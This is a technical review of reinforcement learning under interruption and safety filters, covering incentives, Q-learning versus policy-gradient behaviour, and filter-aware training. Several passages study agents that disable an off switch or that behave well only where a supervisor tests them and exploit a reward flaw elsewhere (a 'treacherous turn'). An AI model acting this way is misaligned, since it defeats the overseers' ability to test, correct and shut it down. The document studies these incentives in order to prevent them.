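An algorithm that adapts to changes that reduce reward can do so in two ways. It may prefer policies that steer toward states with less interference, for example by disabling an off switch or staying out of the supervisor's sight. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. It may also prefer policies that themselves trigger fewer changes in the current state, for example a network whose activations look harmless to an inspector. This is an adversarial policy incentive. "Incentive" here refers only to which policies the algorithm selects.

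They derive these incentives from causal diagrams in which P_A is a variable that may influence both the choice of policy and the reward. Responding to P_A can increase reward only if P_A affects some reward by a path that does not run through the choice of policy, because otherwise the best policy is the same whatever P_A is. The algorithm can have a policy incentive if this path joins the policy's own path to the reward before the policy's path reaches any state, and a state incentive if the two join at a state or later. Reward maximisation allows both incentives. Empirical policy value allows only the state incentive, since it assumes the current action will not be altered. Bellman optimality and virtual policy value allow neither, so they also give an agent no reason to avoid damaging itself.

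### Experiments with the four algorithms

Langlois and Everitt built an environment called Simulation-Oversight to distinguish the algorithms. The agent first chooses between doing a task in reality and doing it in a simulation, and 10% of the time it gets the option it didn't choose. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit. In reality, completing the task properly gives a reward of 2 and exploiting the flaw gives 3. In the simulation, the rewards are 0 and 1. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with "abort", which carries a penalty of 3.

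Each algorithm was trained 100 times for 10 million steps, and its 100 runs all ended in the same policy. The last column gives the average reward per episode, calculated from the rules.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 |
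| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

Choosing reality and completing the task properly would have given a reward of 1.8. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa started out doing this because of how the code broke ties, but then learned policies that received less reward. This happened because the agents explored by acting at random a tenth of the time. About 7% of the simulated tests therefore showed no exploitation, and the supervisor let the real action through. Exploiting the flaw in reality then gave a reward of 3. When the supervisor stepped in, the algorithm recorded an abort, so the bad outcome lowered the value of aborting but not the value of exploiting.

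Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward but needed orders of magnitude more training data. That policy behaves well where the supervisor tests it and exploits the reward flaw where the reward is larger. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until it can gain by not cooperating. They consider Q-learning arguably preferable here despite its poor score, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor. They designed the environment to bring out these differences, so the result confirms the theorems but does not show how common such policies would be elsewhere.

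Langlois and Everitt also ran the algorithms on two small grid worlds by Leike and colleagues. In Off-Switch, the agent has to pass through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button. In Whisky-Gold, a flask on the way to the gold gives a small reward, but after drinking from it the agent acts mostly at random. Langlois and Everitt shrank the Whisky-Gold grid and, after the agent drank, replaced 90% of its actions with random ones biased away from the gold.

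| Algorithm | Presses the button? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

None of the four algorithms achieves the desired behaviour, which is "no" in both columns. Each either accounts for changed actions or does not, and nothing in the training data indicates that an agent should ignore an operator's interruption but avoid drunkenness. The result for Virtual Sarsa in Off-Switch is less certain than the others because individual runs switched between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt suspect that the fixed learning rate they used there made training unstable.

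### Which action the algorithm records

All these results for Q-learning assume that the algorithm observes the executed action. In Langlois and Everitt's pseudocode, the agent submits a policy and then observes this action. Much real software stores the proposed action instead, which reverses the result.

Suppose a filter looks only at the state and the proposed action a, and executes action b with probability F(b | s, a). An algorithm that records a sees an environment with these rewards and transitions:

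- R_F(s, a) = sum over b of F(b | s, a) · R(s, b)
- P_F(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of F(b | s, a) · P(s′ | s, b)

The environment and the filter together form an ordinary Markov decision process. Q-learning converges to the optimal policy for this process, which is the best policy for an agent whose actions pass through the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) states that convergence proofs for tabular Q-learning still hold for such a process, as long as the agent explores enough. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about the Whisky-Gold environment, where Q-learning would learn to avoid the flask if it recorded the actions the agent chose before the whisky changed them.

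A two-state version of the warehouse illustrates this. Indoors, sorting gives a reward of 0.6 and keeps the robot indoors, while going out gives no reward. Outside, carrying boxes gives a reward of 1 per step and keeps the robot outside, while returning gives no reward. When the robot chooses to carry boxes, the operator changes the action to "return" half the time. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the software records the executed action, it logs each intervention as a return indoors with zero reward, which is the reward for any return. It updates the estimate for carrying only on steps when the robot actually carried, so the estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Going out is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sorting once and then going out is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.7, so the robot goes out.

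If the software records the proposed action, half the entries for carrying show no reward and a robot back indoors. Sorting forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The value V of proposing to carry then satisfies

V = 0.5 × (1 + 0.9V) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 6),

which gives V ≈ 5.8. Going out is worth 0.9 × 5.8 ≈ 5.2, less than 6, so the robot stays in and sorts.

| | Executed action recorded | Proposed action recorded |
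|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of carrying | 10 | 5.8 |
| Estimated value of going out | 9 | 5.2 |
| Estimated value of sorting | 8.7 | 6 |
| Learned policy | go out and carry | stay in and sort |
| Its true return while the operator intervenes | 3.1 | 6 |
| Its true return once the operator stops | 9 | 6 |

Q-learning therefore adapts to the operator when the change is hidden and it stores the proposed action, and ignores the operator when it receives an accurate report and stores the executed action. If the operator will be gone after training, storing the executed action is better, because the robot should then go out. If the operator or filter is permanent, storing the proposed action gives a policy that earns more reward. Empirical Sarsa would also keep this robot indoors, but it would estimate the value of carrying at 6.2 because it leaves out the chance that the operator intervenes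 on the current step.

Leike and colleagues encountered this condition with a deep network. They trained Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network, and A2C, an on-policy method, for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button in Off-Switch. The interruptions did not affect the policy Rainbow learned, but only because the team had changed its code to learn from the action the interruption forced instead of the one the agent had proposed.

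Only off-policy algorithms leave this choice open. On-policy ones, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes, have to store the proposed action.

### Filters that respond to the whole policy

Recording the proposed action makes the filter part of an ordinary environment only if the filter's output depends on just the state and that action. In Simulation-Oversight, the supervisor's decision also depends on what the policy would do in a different state. The same proposal in the real task can therefore succeed at first and fail later because the policy's behavior in that other state has changed.

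In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study environments of this sort, where rewards and transitions depend directly on the policy. They prove that an algorithm that learns accurate action values and increasingly picks the highest-valued action can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy.

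Their theorem rules out the deceptive policy that evolution strategies found in Simulation-Oversight. In the simulation, exploiting earns a reward of 1 and completing earns 0 regardless of the rest of the policy, so completing is never ratifiable there. A Q-learner that recorded proposed actions would have to exploit in the simulation if it converged. The supervisor would then abort every real task, and the agent would do best to choose the simulation, as Empirical Sarsa does. An algorithm has to compare whole policies by their total reward to find the deceptive one.

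Bell and colleagues also show that a learner may never settle on a policy. In one example, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who knows the traveller's policy but not the outcome of a random draw, goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value cannot do that, so its policy keeps changing. The empirical policy value equations can fail in a similar way, because each policy makes a different one look better. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and tests an agent built that way on small single-state problems.

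### What the tabular proofs leave open

The most restrictive assumption for safety filters is that every action is still executed occasionally. An operator who intervenes half the time satisfies it, but a filter that always blocks an unsafe action does not. Suppose the warehouse operator changed "carry" to "return" every time. If executed actions were recorded, the estimate for carrying would never change from its starting value. If it started at 0, the robot would learn to stay in and sort. If it started at 20, going out would look worth 18 and sorting only 16.8, so the robot would go out, propose to carry, go back in, and repeat this forever for no reward, even though the record was accurate. If proposed actions were recorded instead, each failed attempt would lower the estimate until the robot stopped trying to carry.

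A deep network has no separate entry for each action, so its estimate for an action that never reaches the environment depends on how it generalises from other actions. The theorems do not cover this generalisation. According to *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), deep actor-critic methods that record proposed actions can overvalue unsafe ones, because many proposals lead to the same executed action and the filter corrects their consequences. The paper's method therefore learns from executed actions, using an algorithm that never searches for the highest estimate among arbitrary proposals.

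*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both the proposed and the executed action. It trains the critic on the executed action and passes the next proposed action through the filter before computing the target. Apart from a bonus for randomness, this is the empirical policy value equation implemented with a deep network, so the critic accounts for future filtering. A separate penalty encourages the policy to propose actions that need no correction, an incentive that the equation does not provide for the current action.

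Whether a Q-learner adapts also depends on how many steps of real reward its target includes. Q-learning ignores changed actions because its target combines the reward from one step with the estimated value of the best next action. Many deep versions, including the standard form of Rainbow, first add up the rewards from several real steps, which may contain altered actions. Leike and colleagues turned off multi-step targets because, with three-step targets, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A deep Q-learner with ordinary settings may therefore adapt to a filter that the tabular theorem implies it will ignore.

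Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, argues that Orseau and Armstrong's way of obtaining indifference, by choosing a suitable policy, requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. Hudson changes the goal instead. The agent can refuse a shutdown without penalty, and its reward for any action is what the action would be worth if the agent refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. It then gains nothing by tampering with the switch. Hudson tested this in a grid world with legitimate and illegitimate shutdown cells and a button to disable each kind. An actor-critic agent trained on the new goal usually disabled only the illegitimate kind and accepted shutdown from the other. Agents with the ordinary goal almost never did this, even when the code forced them to accept every legitimate shutdown signal.

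This debate concerns policies that are still learning. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that once a policy has finished learning, it makes no difference whether one models an intervention as a changed action or as a move to a new state.

The largest gap in these theorems is policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt have no theorem for policy gradients either, but they ran one small experiment. An agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and a filter favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa ignored the filter and put all their probability on the best action, and the filter held their average reward to −0.46. Evolution strategies adapted to the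 filter by putting most of the probability on the worst action, and earned 0.55. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, neither ignored the filter nor adapted to it. It split its probability almost evenly between the two better actions and earned −0.54, less than the algorithms that ignored the filter. Such behaviour may arise because a changed action can bias the gradient.

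## How clipping and projection distort the learning signal

If a policy proposes 1.4, the motor executes 1 and the outcome is good, a policy-gradient method could increase the probability of either action, and the two choices lead to different policies. Increasing the probability of the proposed action gives the correct gradient on average, even if the algorithm has no record of the change. When proposals are beyond the limit, however, that gradient can shrink to almost nothing, and training then no longer brings them back within it.

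### Scoring the proposed action

Suppose the policy proposes action a in state s with probability density π(a|s), and a filter executes T(a) instead. Let Q(s, b) be the value of executing b with the filter in place from then on. In a task with a single decision, the expected return is

J = ∫ π(a|s) · Q(s, T(a)) da.

The policy's parameters affect only π, so only π needs differentiating. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the gradient is

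∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) · Q(s, T(a))].

The factor ∇log π(a|s) is the score of action a, the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more probable. In a task with many decisions, the same expression holds, averaged over the states the policy visits. Multiplying the score of the proposed action by the return that followed therefore gives an unbiased estimate (one that is correct on average), and computing this estimate does not require knowing T. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) derives this result for almost any fixed change of action, including one that keeps a command's direction but discards its size.

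The derivation fails if the filter depends on the policy's parameters, because changing the parameters then also changes T. The filter did depend on them in Langlois and Everitt's experiment with REINFORCE.

PPO uses each batch of experience for several updates and weights every sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Both probabilities have to be those of the proposed action. *MA-FPPO* (2026), a method for training several agents together, recomputes the stored likelihoods from the raw samples and checks that they match before updating the policy.

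### A worked example

Suppose the policy draws its proposed actions from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 0.5. The filter reduces any proposal above 1 to 1, and the reward equals the executed action. If μ rises slightly, a proposal of 0.7 increases and so does its reward, but a proposal of 1.3 is still clipped to 1 and its reward stays the same. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to μ is therefore the probability that a proposal falls below 1.

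| Mean of the proposals | Gradient on the mean | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.00003 | 1.000 |

The gradient is always positive, so the mean keeps drifting outward, though more and more slowly. Until the mean reaches about 2, the drift raises the reward because random proposals fall short of the limit less often. Beyond that, the reward barely increases. Engineers often switch off the randomness after training. Every mean at or above the limit of 1 then gives a reward of exactly 1, so drifting past the limit does not increase the reward.

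A mean far above the clipping limit slows relearning if the task changes. Suppose the reward becomes the negative of the executed action, so the policy should now propose low values. The gradients keep their size and change sign. With a step size of 0.1 and exact gradients, the mean needs about 110 updates to return from 2 to 1, but about 40,000 to return from 3. This resembles windup, but the excess is stored in the policy's parameters. Plain gradient ascent would need just as many updates to move the mean from 1 to 3, but random gradient errors or parameters shared between states can move it there sooner.

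One such influence is the entropy bonus, a small reward for random behaviour that many PPO implementations add to encourage exploration. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its standard deviation, so the bonus widens the proposals without moving their mean. When the mean is near the limit, wider proposals lose reward, which counteracts the bonus. At a mean of 1, the reward's gradient on the logarithm of the standard deviation is −0.20, which outweighs a bonus with weight 0.001. At a mean of 3, the gradient is only −0.00007, so the bonus outweighs it and the proposals spread out. More of them then fall below the limit, which strengthens the outward push on the mean. In this example, the mean and standard deviation can grow together indefinitely.

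He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, found means far outside the limits in a much larger task. They used PPO with clipping to train a simulated body with 80 muscles to walk. The mean lay outside the executable range for 82% of the muscle commands, and 89% of the executed commands were within 5% of a limit. Removing the randomness lowered the 89% only to 84%. The policy still walked well, so these means were not necessarily mistakes. But when the body had 14 motors instead of muscles, under 10% of its commands were near a limit.

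The team then replaced clipping with a smooth S-shaped function and varied only the entropy bonus. With the usual bonus, computed from the proposals, 71% of commands were near a limit, compared with 30% without a bonus and 19% with a bonus computed from the executed actions. A bonus on executed actions pulls the mean inward because proposals that all end up at the limit have little variety once executed. Penalties on the mean kept it within the limits at least as well. The usual bonus doesn't account for the change between proposed and executed actions, so that change affects the policy even though the policy gradient is correct.

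### Scoring the executed action

Storing the executed action can work for Q-learning, but it causes an error in a policy gradient if the algorithm computes that action's likelihood from the density of the proposed actions.

In the example, the score of an action b with respect to the mean μ is (b − μ)/0.25. At a mean of 1, every proposal above the limit becomes 1 and gets a score of 0, while proposals below it keep their negative scores. No positive scores remain to offset them, so the estimated gradient averages −0.30, although the true gradient is 0.50. At a mean of 2, nearly every executed action is 1, with a score of −4, so the estimate is close to −4 instead of 0.02.

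Most implementations first subtract the average reward, which affects how noisy the estimates are but should not change their average. Here it changes the average to 0.34 at a mean of 1 and 0.006 at a mean of 2. The sign is now right, but the size is still wrong. The error arises because the estimates assume the actions follow the bell curve, while the distribution of executed actions has a spike of probability at exactly 1. Eisenach and colleagues therefore class updating on the clipped action as off-policy.

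### The dispute over bias

Several papers state that clipping a bell-curve policy biases its gradient even when the algorithm scores the proposal. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, give a formula for the bias, following earlier work by Chou and colleagues. For an upper limit h, it is the average over proposals a beyond h of

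∇log π(a|s) · [Q(s, h) − Q(s, a)].

If the environment clips a to h, proposing a has exactly the same consequences as proposing h, so the two values are equal and the bracketed term is zero. It is nonzero only if Q(s, a) stands for what would happen if the environment could execute a in full, which is a different task. A learned critic that takes the action as an input can introduce a real bias if it extrapolates past the limit. Whether clipping causes bias therefore depends on how the algorithm models Q, as Eisenach and colleagues also note.

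Petrazzini and Antonelo replaced the bell curve with a Beta distribution, which produces only actions within the allowed range. On a simulated moon landing, the deterministic versions of the trained policies averaged 267 points with the Beta distribution and 226 with the bell curve, over five training runs each. This result is a good reason to try a Beta distribution, but it isn't evidence that clipping biases learning, because the two distributions also explore differently and give gradient estimates with different amounts of noise.

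*Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), a paper on teaching a legged robot to skateboard, repeats the claim of bias and adds that the mean of a bell curve can grow indefinitely past the limit. This growth does occur, but it occurs in the worked example even with an exact gradient, so removing bias would not stop it.

### Clipped action policy gradient

Even a correct estimate can be needlessly noisy. When the policy's mean is 1, proposed actions of 1.1 and 2 have scores of 0.4 and 4, so the second moves the mean ten times as far, even though the environment executed 1 and gave the same reward both times.

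Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, remove this difference. With a lower limit α and an upper limit β, they replace the score by

- ∇log P(a ≤ α), if the proposal is at or below α
- ∇log π(a|s), if it lies between the limits
- ∇log P(a ≥ β), if it is at or above β

All proposals beyond a limit then get the same score. In the example, it is about 1.6 for every proposal above 1. This number is the average of the ordinary scores above the limit, so the estimate remains unbiased. To see why, integrate over the proposals above β:

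∫ π · ∇log π da = ∇ ∫ π da = ∇P(a ≥ β) = P(a ≥ β) · ∇log P(a ≥ β).

The variance falls because the differences between the scores carried no information about the reward. At a mean of 1, it drops from 2.06 to 1.33 per sample, and at a mean of 2, from 3.80 to 0.34. Subtracting the average reward already removes much of this noise. At a mean of 1, subtraction alone lowers the variance to 0.77, and adding the new score lowers it only to 0.74. The new score should help more in longer tasks, where later events make returns vary for reasons unrelated to the size of the excess, and the ordinary score multiplies that variation.

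In Fujita and Maeda's tests on one-step problems, the clipped version consistently learned faster with batches of five samples. With batches of 100, the two versions performed about the same, since averaging over many samples also removes noise. They then compared both versions on ten simulated control tasks, with 50 runs each. One of the largest gains was on a humanoid trained with PPO for 10 million steps, where the return averaged over training was about 3,650 with the clipped version and about 3,110 with the other. The clipped version was not statistically significantly worse on any task.

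Eisenach and colleagues prove that when a filter changes actions by any fixed rule, computing the policy gradient from the executed action's own distribution removes exactly the variance that comes from the part of the proposed action that never affects the environment. In a navigation task where only the direction of a command mattered, this roughly halved the variance.

These methods require the clipping limits as input. Without them, an algorithm can still compute an unbiased gradient from the proposed actions, so for this kind of policy, hiding a clip from training only makes learning noisier.

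### Projection and policies without randomness

Many continuous-control algorithms train a deterministic policy, which proposes one action per state. Because such a policy has no probability density over actions to score, the algorithm uses the critic to estimate how a small change in the action would change the value, then updates the policy in the direction that increases it. If a filter projects the action onto a safe set, this update has to account for the projection.

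Suppose a drone can push forward by at most 1 but has no limit on sideways push. The policy proposes 1.4 forward and 0.2 to the right, and the filter executes 1 and 0.2. At the executed action, the critic's estimated value rises by 3 per unit of forward push and by 2 per unit of push to the right. A small change in the proposed forward push doesn't change what the drone does, so the correct gradient for the proposal is 0 forward and 2 to the right.

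Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, give the general formula. The gradient is

∇J = E[∇π(s) · M · ∇Q],

where π(s) is now the proposed action itself and the critic's gradient ∇Q refers to the executed one. The matrix M describes how the executed action responds to a small change in the proposal. If the boundary of the safe set is flat, M keeps the part of the gradient that runs along the boundary and deletes the part that points across it. It changes nothing if the proposal is already safe.

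An algorithm that is unaware of the filter leaves out M, which generally biases the gradient. In the drone example, the gradient would be 3 forward and 2 to the right. Every update would raise the policy's forward proposal, and the updates would not shrink as the proposal moved further past the boundary. This is a much stronger cause of drift than the one in the bell-curve example. For a single state and a flat boundary, the executed action would still move correctly, because the filter discards the excess. But a neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so an update that achieves nothing in one state can make the policy worse in another.

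Projection onto a curved boundary also weakens the learning signal for sideways changes to the proposed action. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposed action lies at a distance of 3 from the centre, moving it sideways by 0.3 moves the executed action by only about 0.1. The further the proposed action drifts from the safe set, the less a given sideways correction changes the executed action.

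For random policies, Gros and colleagues conclude, as with clipping, that the algorithm should score the original sample and combine that score with the value of the action the filter executed. This avoids computing the density of the executed actions, which concentrates on the boundary. They extend the result to predictive filters, provided that how the filter chooses between safe plans doesn't depend on the policy's parameters.

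Gros and colleagues also show that projection can make a policy obtained by Q-learning suboptimal, even if the critic is perfect for every safe action, because the safe action closest to the best action is not always the best safe action. Suppose the value of pushing f forward and r to the right is −(f − 2)² − 10(r − f)². The best action is f = 2 and r = 2, with a value of 0. If forward push is limited to 1, projection executes f = 1 and r = 2, which has a value of −11, although the drone could have pushed f = 1 and r = 1 for a value of −1. They therefore recommend searching for the highest value among the safe actions only, both when acting and when computing the learning target.

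### The filter as part of the environment or of the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a policy whose actions pass through a projection. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, so the critic learns the value of proposed actions and the training algorithm needs no information about the filter. The second makes the filter the last layer of the policy, so the critic learns the value of executed actions and the gradient passes back through the projection, as in the formula with M.

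The best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment. In both designs, the policy proposes an action based on the state, the filter maps the proposal to a safe action, and that action leads to a reward and a new state. The filter leaves safe proposals unchanged, so any safe behaviour remains possible in either design.

They can still learn differently, because action aliasing causes problems at a different point in each. When the boundary of the safe set is smooth, all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to it lead to the same executed action. At a corner, all proposals within a wedge lead to the same executed action. In the drone example, proposals of 1.1, 1.4 and 8 forward, each with 0.2 to the right, have identical consequences.

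If the filter belongs to the environment, an accurate critic gives the same value to all proposals that the filter maps to the same action. Its value estimate is therefore flat in the direction back to the safe set, so a deterministic policy gets no signal to return. Markgraf and colleagues call this the flat-lining critic.

If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only safe actions and has no such plateau. The learning signal is lost in the projection instead. The projection's Jacobian, the matrix of responses that Gros and colleagues build into M, is rank-deficient, so some changes to the proposed action leave the executed action unchanged. At a corner of a two-dimensional safe set, the Jacobian is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that state. Researchers call this the zero-gradient problem.

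The two designs produce exactly the same updates for a group of algorithms, including A2C, that use random policies and a critic that estimates only the value of states. These algorithms evaluate an action by the rewards that followed it and the estimated values of the states it led to, which are the same whether the action is recorded as proposed or as executed. Both designs then multiply the result by the score of the original proposal. If the two designs start with the same parameters and receive the same experience, they therefore have the same parameters after every update. The proof does not cover SAC or PPO, whose clipped probability ratios Markgraf and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

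Stochastic policies can escape the plateau as long as some of their proposed actions land inside the safe set, where different actions can produce different values. In the worked example, half of the proposals land inside when the policy's mean is 1, but only about three in 100,000 do when the mean is 3.

### How an inaccurate critic can help

The plateau exists in the true values, which a neural network only approximates. Suppose the best action is 0.5, the value falls steadily from there to the limit at 1, and it is constant for all proposals beyond. A network fitted to this data tends to round off the corner at 1, so its estimate keeps falling for a short distance past the limit, and its slope there leads back into the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues suggest that such errors may reduce the problem when the filter is part of the environment. When the filter is part of the policy, the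 software computes the Jacobian exactly, without the approximation error that could reduce the problem. They therefore expect aliasing to do more damage in that design, and their experiments with a deterministic policy support this.

However, this error can bring proposals back within the limit only if it makes the estimated values fall beyond it. In the earlier example, the reward rose all the way to the limit, so a network that smoothed the corner there would estimate values that kept rising just beyond it. The policy would then propose actions further outside the limit. This would not reduce its reward while the filter was in place, but it would make the proposals harder to bring back.

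A critic can also be unreliable beyond the limits because it has little data there. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) attributes unstable and inefficient learning to frequent clipping, which causes a mismatch between the policy's outputs and the targets the critic learns from. Smoothly squashing the output into the allowed range does not always solve this problem. When the paper's method learned in an unbounded space and squashed the result, actions near the limits dominated the updates and the policy increasingly chose extreme actions.

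### Restoring the lost direction

The common remedy is to include the size of the correction in the learning signal. A policy then does worse by proposing 8 than by proposing 1.1, even though the filter executes the same action in both cases. Markgraf and colleagues compare three ways of doing this.

The usual intervention penalty subtracts w · ‖a − T(a)‖² from the reward, where w is a weight and ‖a − T(a)‖² is the squared size of the correction. In the worked example with a weight of 1, the gradient at a mean of 3 changes from 0.00003 to about −4, and the mean settles near 1.05. The penalty has to grow with the size of the correction, because a fixed penalty for every intervention, like the 0.001 in the docking task, lowers the plateau but leaves it flat.

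Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic's value estimates also include penalties for later interventions. Suppose an action needs a correction with a penalty of 0.04, but leads to a state where the filter intervenes at each of the next ten steps, with a penalty of 1 each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted penalty is about 5.9. The policy can therefore learn to avoid such states by choosing actions well inside the safe set.

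A per-sample loss adds the squared distance directly to the policy's loss and leaves the reward unchanged. For a stochastic policy, Markgraf and colleagues use the distance between the mean proposal and its projection. This term counts only the current correction, so it would be 0.04 in the case just described. Because it is zero inside the safe set, it can pull proposals back to the boundary but has no influence on them after that.

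The difference is visible in the worked example. The rewards below do not include the penalty or loss.

| Weight | Mean with intervention penalty | Average reward | Mean with per-sample loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.97 | 1.59 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 0.81 |

A large weight on the intervention penalty pushes the mean far below the limit, because random proposals above the limit are heavily penalized. If engineers then switch off the randomness, the policy still executes 0.50, although 1 is safe and earns twice as much. The per-sample loss cannot cause this, since it depends on the mean and vanishes once the mean is safe. But if the filter's interventions are themselves harmful, for example because they jolt a passenger, the engineers may want the lower mean.

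*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a per-sample loss with PPO, partly because its filter relies on a linear approximation that becomes less accurate the further it has to move an action. The filter is therefore more reliable when proposals are close to the safe set.

The weight on a safety loss is hard to choose. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that this weight determines how much performance the policy gives up, and that the right value depends on the problem. Its method trains a policy on a fixed set of demonstrations and avoids a weighted sum by alternating between updates for the task and updates toward the projected actions. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* regresses the policy toward executed actions, giving more weight to actions that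 turned out better than expected and to steps where the filter intervened. Every target is a safe action, so a policy that proposes an unsafe action always receives a signal back toward safe ones.

A penalty critic is Markgraf and colleagues' own proposal, for use when the filter is part of the policy. Adding a penalty to the reward doesn't solve the problem in that design, because the gradient would still have to pass through the projection, which deletes the missing direction again. They therefore train a second critic on the proposed actions. Its target is

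w · ‖a − T(a)‖² + γ · (its own estimate for the next state and proposal),

so it predicts the discounted sum of all future penalties. The policy follows the gradient of the ordinary critic through the projection, and subtracts the gradient of the penalty critic, which reaches the proposal directly. Like a penalty in the reward, this can move proposals into the interior of the safe set and takes later interventions into account. The ordinary critic continues to estimate the task's reward alone.

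The two designs then again optimise the same objective, but not the original one. With a penalty in the reward or a penalty critic, the policy maximises return minus the expected total penalty for corrections. With a per-sample loss, it gives up return only to reduce the current correction. In each case, the best policy under the new objective may have a lower return behind the filter than the best policy under the old one. This loss of return is smallest when the actions that serve the task are already well inside the safe set, and largest when the best safe action lies on its boundary, where a policy that explores at random will keep leaving the set.

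## When training behind a filter costs no performance

A filter alone need not lower the best return a policy can reach, although a penalty for interventions can. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with an ideal filter, training can approach the return of the best policy that never fails. The result holds even though the training algorithm records only the proposed actions and has no information about how the filter changed them.

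### The perfect filter

The theorem concerns a safety-critical decision process, which is a Markov decision process with a set of failure states, such as collisions. The goal is to maximize expected return among policies that have zero probability of ever reaching a failure state. Many benchmarks instead limit the expected cost of violations, which permits rare crashes.

Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it can lead to is also in Ω*. A perfect filter φ executes φ(s, a) when the policy proposes a in state s, and meets two conditions:

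- φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe

The filter may replace an unsafe proposal with any safe action, so both projection and a failsafe controller can qualify. Together, the environment and the filter form a filtered decision process, in which proposing a has the reward and consequences of executing φ(s, a). Oh and colleagues prove three claims about it:

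- Safety: if every training episode starts in Ω*, the system never leaves it, however bad the policy is.
- Convergence: an algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
- Optimality: if a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best policy that never fails.

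The comparison is with the best safe policy. A policy without a filter may still earn more by accepting some crashes.

### Why the optimum survives

The safety claim follows by induction, since each action executed from a state in Ω* leads only to states in Ω*. The filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process, like the warehouse with proposed actions recorded, so existing convergence proofs apply under the same conditions on exploration and step sizes. These proofs cover tabular Q-learning and the idealised procedure on which SAC is based, but not deep networks in general.

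A small example shows why the best return is the same. Suppose that, in some state, braking is worth 2, coasting is worth 5 and accelerating is unsafe. If the filter replaces accelerating with braking, the three proposals are worth 2, 5 and 2. The maximum is 5, as it would be for a policy that could choose only safe actions. In general, every output of the filter is a safe action, and every safe action is an output because the filter leaves it unchanged. Therefore

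max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a).

The filtered process and the safety-critical process thus have the same Bellman optimality equation. That equation has only one solution, so the optimal values are equal in every state. A policy's return in the filtered process also equals the return of its executed actions in the original environment, because the states and rewards are the same.

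If the filter replaced accelerating with coasting instead, proposing either action would be worth 5, so a policy could propose accelerating forever and still be optimal. Random replacement would break this tie. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) wraps the environment in a safety guard that picks a substitute uniformly at random from the safe actions. With that guard, proposing to accelerate would be worth 3.5, the average of braking and coasting, so an optimal policy would not do it.

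Hunt and colleagues had already proved that an algorithm that finds the best policy in an environment will find the best safe policy once their guard is in place. In the 2026 published version of their paper, Oh and colleagues argue that earlier results of this kind do not characterise the largest safe set. Without that characterisation, "best safe policy" may mean only the best policy that a particular filter allows.

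### Tests in simulation

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheeled car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In Goal, the car must reach a fixed point without hitting any of the four pillars or the surrounding wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

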